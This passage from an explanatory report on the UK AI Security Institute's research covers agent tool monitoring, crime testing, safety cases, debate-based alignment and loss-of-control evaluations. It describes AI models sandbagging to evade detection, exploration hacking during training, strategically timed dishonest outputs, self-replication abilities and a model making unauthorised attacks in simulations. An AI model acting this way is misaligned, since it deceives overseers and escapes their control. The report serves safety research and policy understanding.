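The risks studied under societal resilience can arise even if nobody means harm. For example, many customers might each have an AI agent that moves their savings at the first sign of trouble at their bank. Even if every agent worked as intended, they could cause a bank run by all withdrawing money at once.

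The Institute set up a team to track such risks, and in AISI's *Navigating the uncharted* (2025) the team chose four to begin with:

- overreliance on AI for critical decisions, such as running an energy grid;
- emotional dependence;
- fraud and other crime;
- instability in the financial system.

The team planned to map where people use AI, measure who is vulnerable, build monitoring systems and test possible solutions. Its most detailed published work so far is on mapping use and building monitoring systems. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) studied the tools that developers make for AI agents. A model on its own can only produce text or other content, so what an agent can do to the outside world depends on its tools, which might let it read a calendar or send money.

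Stein studied tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the most common open standard for connecting agents to other software. Developers publish these tools in bundles called servers. He collected candidate servers from the code-sharing site GitHub and the registry Smithery, then used a language model to discard entries that weren't real servers. This left 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools, published between November 2024 and February 2026.

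The language model then sorted the tools into three kinds. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something, for example by editing a file or sending an email. Fourteen experts checked samples of the model's classifications and agreed with 81% of them. To estimate the stakes, Stein matched each tool to an occupation and used an American survey that asks workers how much their decisions affect other people. He also collected download figures for about a fifth of the servers.

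Software development accounted for 67% of the tools and 90% of server downloads. Action tools' share of downloads rose from 27% to 65% in 16 months, largely because of general-purpose tools that let an agent control a web browser or a whole computer. Most action tools served medium-stakes occupations, but finance had unusually many tools for high-stakes occupations. The number of servers that could make payments grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. Stein found signs that AI had helped build 6% of new servers in January 2025 and 62% by February 2026.

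Downloads are a rough measure of use, because a developer may install a server and never run it, and many companies use private tools that Stein couldn't count. He also treated each download of a server as one use of every tool in it, so a popular server with 20 action tools counts for far more than one with a single tool for reading data. Some of the rise in action tools could therefore reflect how developers bundle them. Stein also puts the American share of downloads at about 50% in one place and 57% in another, and the figures come from a registry used mainly in the West.

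But the method can give early warning. Someone published an unofficial tool for Google Calendar in December 2024, four months before Anthropic built one into its chatbot and eight months before OpenAI did. Stein worked with the Bank of England, which could use this kind of data to decide which companies to question about payments by AI agents. He expects the method to become less useful as agents switch to general-purpose tools, because you can't tell from a browser tool's existence whether an agent is buying groceries or trading shares. The method would stop working if agents built their own tools as they needed them.

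The *Frontier AI Trends Report* has an earlier, smaller version of this work in its section on critical infrastructure. AISI wrote that autonomous AI systems were already "being deployed within critical sectors such as finance". But AISI took its data from public listings of tools and hadn't checked whether the tools did what their publishers claimed. The section has no evidence on energy, water or telecommunications, even though overreliance in such systems was one of the team's four priorities.

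More than a year after the team promised to stress-test solutions, it had published much more monitoring of the spread of agents than research on how to make that spread safer. The agenda put measurement first and promised mitigations once there was enough evidence. A regulator also needs to know how many agents can move money before it writes rules for them. Stein proposes some protections, such as requiring a person to approve large transfers, but he didn't test them. The Institute's other work in this area also leans towards measurement, including a February 2026 pilot study of how much AI raises workers' productivity.

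### Crime

The criminal misuse team began by testing whether models comply with criminal requests, using another model to grade the answers. Some requests were plainly harmful, and others could have had an innocent purpose. The team reworded or repeated requests to enlarge the set. If a model gave substantial answers to many requests, the team concluded that the model's training to refuse them was weak.

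In the agenda, the AI Security Institute listed three limits of this test: it used only text, it measured only compliance, and it gave the model a single chance to answer each question. These limits matter for fraud because a scammer might want a cloned voice and would ask follow-up questions. Compliance is also a poor measure of danger, because a model can comply by giving advice that anyone could find with a search engine. The Institute therefore promised uplift studies and tests with images, audio and video.

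In February 2026 the Institute published a framework for measuring how much text-based models can assist in three complex fraud and cybercrime scenarios. This addresses the most serious of the three limits, because it measures how useful a model is to a criminal and not only whether it refuses. Complex scenarios should also reveal more than isolated questions do. The framework covers only text, but the same month the Institute announced a partnership with ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, to study the security and social effects of voice systems.

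The agenda also described child sexual abuse material as an "emerging area" for the Institute. In December 2025 the Institute set out how it was working with government and outside experts to prevent people from using AI to make and spread such images. The criminal misuse team has published little for a team that ministers presented as a central part of the Institute's new identity, though some of its work with the police and the Home Office is presumably secret.

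### Grants

The Institute has also paid outside researchers to work on these problems. It opened the Systemic Safety Grants in October 2024, offering up to £200,000 per project, and announced 20 recipients on 3 April 2025. The 20 awards therefore total at most £4 million.

The £5 million Challenge Fund followed in March 2025. It was open to researchers, technologists and organisations working on AI security more broadly, and the societal resilience team used it to support research on its four priorities. Beaumont (2025) wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* that the Institute's funding programmes together had drawn thousands of proposals.

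As of late October 2026, the Institute's blog had no headlines announcing findings from either programme. Some results may have appeared elsewhere, since academics usually publish in their own journals, though this can take years. But the grants were supposed to help produce the protections that the Institute's own societal research has mostly lacked, and the Institute has not yet published an account of which projects worked.

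## How does the Institute hope to show that an advanced AI system is safe?

A test can show that an AI system is dangerous, but a test that finds no danger is much weaker evidence that the system is safe, because the testers may have missed something or the system may have done badly on purpose. The Institute therefore wants developers to write safety cases, which set out the reasoning for why a system is safe, step by step, so that sceptics can challenge it.

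### Safety cases

The argument in a safety case has to connect each claim to its evidence. Suppose a developer claims that its model cannot help a beginner break into a company's network, and offers the model's poor scores on hacking tasks as evidence. The developer also has to explain why those tasks resemble a real break-in and why the scores reflect the best the model can do.

In August 2024 the AI Security Institute announced a series of projects to sketch safety cases for models more advanced than any that then existed, focusing on loss of control. Its template that November addressed the easier problem of arguing that a model lacks dangerous hacking abilities. Under the template, the developer lists the ways someone could do harm with the model, chooses test tasks that stand in for the steps involved, and explains what the scores imply about each danger.

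The argument that a model is safe because it lacks dangerous abilities works only while the model is weak. By spring 2026 two models had completed one of the Institute's simulated attacks from start to finish, so their developers could hardly make this argument. It also fails if a model can hide its abilities. In December 2025 the Institute published the results of a game in which one team trained models to underperform and another tried ten methods of detecting them. The second team could not reliably tell which models were underperforming.

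Once a model has a dangerous ability, its developer can argue instead that safeguards keep people from using that ability. The Institute published an example of this argument in May 2025. In the example, an imaginary developer hires people to attack its safeguards, measures how much effort they need, and estimates how many would-be criminals that effort would deter. The developer has to repeat the exercise after release because a new attack can invalidate the estimate. The Institute announced one such attack, an automated jailbreaking technique, in February 2026.

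At least two large developers have adopted safety cases. Google DeepMind's safety framework of September 2025 requires a safety case review before release once a model reaches certain dangerous abilities. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it had introduced safety cases, with one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release.

After a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people, Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case had been little more than a paperwork exercise. Its writers had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. An AI company has an even stronger motive to reach that conclusion about its own product, so a safety case provides little assurance unless an outsider with access to the system can challenge it. The Institute could challenge safety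 cases, but it has no power to demand the documents.

### The alignment team's plan

Arguments about inability and safeguards would not be enough for a system that could cause a catastrophe by itself and evade its restrictions. Its developer would have to show that the system would not try to cause one. In a post published the day after the agenda, AISI's alignment team explained how it hoped to make that possible, starting from the position that no known technical protection is reliable beyond AGI.

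The team plans to take a promising alignment method and write a safety case sketch as though a developer were relying on the method. It then tries to restate each gap in the sketch as a precise problem in an existing field, such as theoretical computer science, and pays specialists to work on it. A mathematician could solve one of these problems without understanding the rest of the case. The team thought it already knew of enough problems for ten times as many theorists to work on alignment.

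The team began with honesty because a deceptive system could hide what its operators most need to know. People could ask an honest system whether a plan would cause harm. Honesty is also easier to define than good behaviour in general, and people can sometimes check it. An honest system could help with the rest of alignment research without secretly sabotaging it, although the team acknowledged that it might still be wrong.

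To support claims about honesty, the team looks for "asymptotic guarantees", which are proofs that a system will have a stated property if its training has enough good data, time and computing capacity. The law of large numbers, a familiar result of this sort, guarantees that the average of enough fair coin tosses will approach one half, but you still have to show that your coin is fair and that you have tossed it enough times. Likewise, a developer would need separate evidence that real training gets close to the ideal in the proof.

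The team's approach is a compromise between experiment and mathematical proof. The team fears that experiments on current models reveal too little about much more capable ones, and that a complete proof about a real AI system may be too hard to achieve.

### Debate

The team's first sketch relies on debate, a method that Geoffrey Irving proposed with two colleagues at OpenAI in 2018. Irving was the Institute's chief scientist when the agenda appeared. In a debate, two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, and training rewards the winner. For example, one system might write 50,000 lines of code and claim that they contain no hidden way in for attackers. The judge doesn't have time to check every line, but a rival system rewarded for exposing faults can point to one suspicious line, and the judge needs to check only that. If the rival catches every trick, the first system does best by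 writing code without tricks.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by faking results. The company would have to defend four claims.

**Training has taught the systems to debate well.** A proof about ideal debaters doesn't apply if the real ones debate badly. One danger is "exploration hacking", in which a model avoids trying certain strategies during training so that training never reinforces them. AISI suggests checking for this by freezing one debater and continuing to train its opponent. If the frozen debater's results hardly suffer, it was probably not holding back. Mathematical theory is less help, because the standard results on when training gets close to the best outcome cover only simple problems in which training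 can't get stuck before reaching it.

**The game rewards correct answers.** The main threat to this claim is the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater presents an argument with, say, 1,000 steps, one of which is wrong. The honest debater may know the conclusion is false but be unable to find the wrong step. A step picked at random has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the wrong one. In the worst cases, honesty would be a losing strategy, because a dishonest debater can build the argument quickly, while the time needed to refute it grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

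The team proposes prover-estimator debate as a remedy. One system, the prover, breaks its argument into steps, and the other, the estimator, gives the probability that each step is true. The prover can challenge any probability as too high or too low, and the debate then moves to that step. In the example, the estimator can rate every step 99.9% likely. If the steps are independent, the chance that all 1,000 are true is only about 37%, so the argument fails even though nobody has found the mistake.

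*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, June 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, an honest debater can win this game with about as much computation as its opponent. The most important condition is stability, meaning that small changes in the probabilities must not overturn the conclusion. The 1,000-step argument is unstable because raising each step from 99.9% to 100% raises the probability of the conclusion from 37% to 100%. Some true conclusions may be supported only by unstable arguments like this one, and the proof doesn't cover them. This is a serious restriction because AISI expects most real reasoning to contain at least one unstable point. The team hopes to show that avoiding deliberate mistakes requires less stability than avoiding accidental ones.

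Human judges are another weakness. They may be reliably wrong about some subjects, and a debater could learn to steer arguments towards those subjects.

**The system will behave similarly once it is in use.** Real work will differ from the training examples. The company could keep training the system during use, which would correct new forms of dishonesty, but perhaps only after the system gave some dishonest answers. The team also wants ways to find inputs that would make a model misbehave before those inputs occur in real use.

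**It is enough for the system to be right most of the time.** Even if the other three claims hold, the mathematics usually guarantees only a high success rate. A system that gives one dishonest output in 10,000 would give about 100 in a million. If these occur at random, most will probably affect unimportant tasks and do little damage. But a capable system might choose when to fail. It could give all 100 when writing the code that protects the company's servers and still have the same success rate.

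Standard theory treats the failures as random, so it doesn't cover this case. One simple precaution is to combine many outputs so that no single answer decides anything important. This works better for questions with short answers than for large pieces of software, which can be written acceptably in countless ways. A model could pick a version that contains a weakness it can exploit later. The team wants a way to choose among acceptable answers randomly enough to prevent this, and lists it as an open problem.

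### Objections to the plan

One reader of the team's post doubted that debate would work, but thought that many of the problems it raised would be useful to solve anyway. A member of the team agreed that this mattered. The reader objected more fundamentally to defining each problem precisely before solving it, because some concepts may be too large to define that way. For example, the reader asked which errors would not count as systematic, given a detailed enough picture of human judgement. The reader thought researchers should study how AI systems can safely learn such concepts, because nobody will be able to write them down in advance.

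The team member replied that a debate method could work without anyone knowing where people go wrong. It could assume that judges are mistaken on some small, unknown share of questions, then check whether that many mistakes could reverse the result. If so, the system would report that it was uncertain. The team member conceded that this was still a big assumption about people, though a weaker one than assuming that their errors are random. The reply partly answers the objection, but a system that often reports uncertainty on hard questions would be of limited use for the work that people most need help with.

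It is also hard to test a method meant for systems that nobody has built. AISI described three approaches. In "sandwiching", researchers give a non-expert an AI assistant and see whether the pair can match an expert. The team pointed out that models may be unusually easy to align on tasks people can check, which would hide the failures that matter. Researchers can also test the assumptions of a safety case directly, without giving a model any superhuman task. In the third approach, which is adversarial, one group trains bad goals into a model, another applies the alignment method without knowing what the first group did, and researchers measure how much bad behaviour remains. This is probably the most convincing of the three, though a planted goal may be easier to remove than one the model developed by itself.

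The team said it was "currently far" from being able to write a safety case based on asymptotic guarantees. A month later, the prover-estimator proof made real progress on one of the four claims, but it did not show whether actual training would produce debaters that behave as the theory assumes. The plan also depends on theorists solving the theoretical problems before companies build the systems in question, and the team gave no timetable.

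### The Alignment Project

The Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 to pay outside researchers for this kind of work. It started with £15 million and partners that included Canada's AI safety institute, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. By 19 February 2026, when the Institute announced the first 60 projects, new partners had brought the total to £27 million. That is at most £450,000 per project on average. The total is almost seven times the most that the Systemic Safety Grants could have paid out.

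The project covers much more than debate. AISI's *Our priority research areas* includes control as well as alignment, and groups its questions by academic discipline, roughly from the most theoretical to the most experimental, so that specialists can easily find their own field. Applicants can also propose work that is not on the list. This breadth protects the Institute if debate does not work, but the more widely it spreads the money, the less likely the projects are to fill the gaps in any one safety case.

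Involving AI companies helps because they have money, computing power and a practical need for the results. But they would also benefit if the field settled on standards of proof that their own models could meet, so the government has good reason to keep control of what gets funded.

In early 2026 AISI expected to reopen applications that summer. By late October there was no announcement on its blog of a second group of projects or of any findings from the first. Eight months is not long for theoretical research, so the lack of announcements is only weak evidence of failure.

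### How close is loss of control?

The Institute also tries to measure the danger that its alignment plan responds to. For example, it tests for self-replication, the ability of an AI system to copy itself to other computers and keep running there without permission. A system that could do this would be hard to switch off. In April 2025 the Institute released RepliBench, a set of tests that splits self-replication into smaller abilities, such as obtaining money and computing power, copying the model's own files and staying active on a new machine.

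In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI reported that success rates on its self-replication tests had risen from under 5% to over 60% in two years. The 60% figure is not the chance that a model would escape, because the tests are simplified and cover separate steps, while a real attempt would need every step to work. A model with a 60% chance at each of four independent steps would complete all four only about 13% of the time. A real attempt would also face defenders trying to stop it.

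A model may be able to cause harm without being inclined to. According to the government's announcement of the Institute's findings, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, no model had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour in its tests. The government also stressed that the results were neither a prediction nor an assessment of real-world risk.

Agents attacked real targets during the AI Security Institute's cyber tests in July 2026, which undercut the reassurance about behaviour from about seven months earlier. In September the Institute found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. These attacks are better evidence of what systems are inclined to do than any score for ability, though none of them was self-replication. The Institute's control team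 works on keeping systems from doing serious damage even when the systems can't be trusted.

On 29 November 2026 the Institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, sent the Prime Minister a letter about these risks, which the government published the next day. They wrote that companies increasingly use AI to build their next models. As a result, "recursive" self-improvement, in which AI develops better AI without human involvement, had "come a lot closer in recent months", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The directors were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI could become too capable for people to oversee and control. They also saw "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

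That last judgement is close to the one the alignment team had started from 18 months earlier, but AI progress had sped up since then. *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) reported that the doubling time for hacking tasks had fallen from eight months to under five by February 2026, and that the strongest models since then were improving faster still. These figures support the warning about growing abilities, but they don't measure how well people can oversee AI. The claim that abilities will outrun control is the directors' judgement, which is how they presented it.

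Burnham told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that the world was nearing "a dangerous tipping point". He wants the G20 group of large economies to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI during Britain's presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four principles for it:

- people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in;
- developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents;
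- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
- AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

The principle of independent checks could give safety cases an official role, because experts would need a stated argument to examine. But Burnham offered companies the Institute's help with evaluations and did not announce a legal duty to accept it. The government also pointed to £500 million in the Budget, which has to cover testing frontier AI, cyber defences, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. The Prime Minister's Office said the Institute would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.
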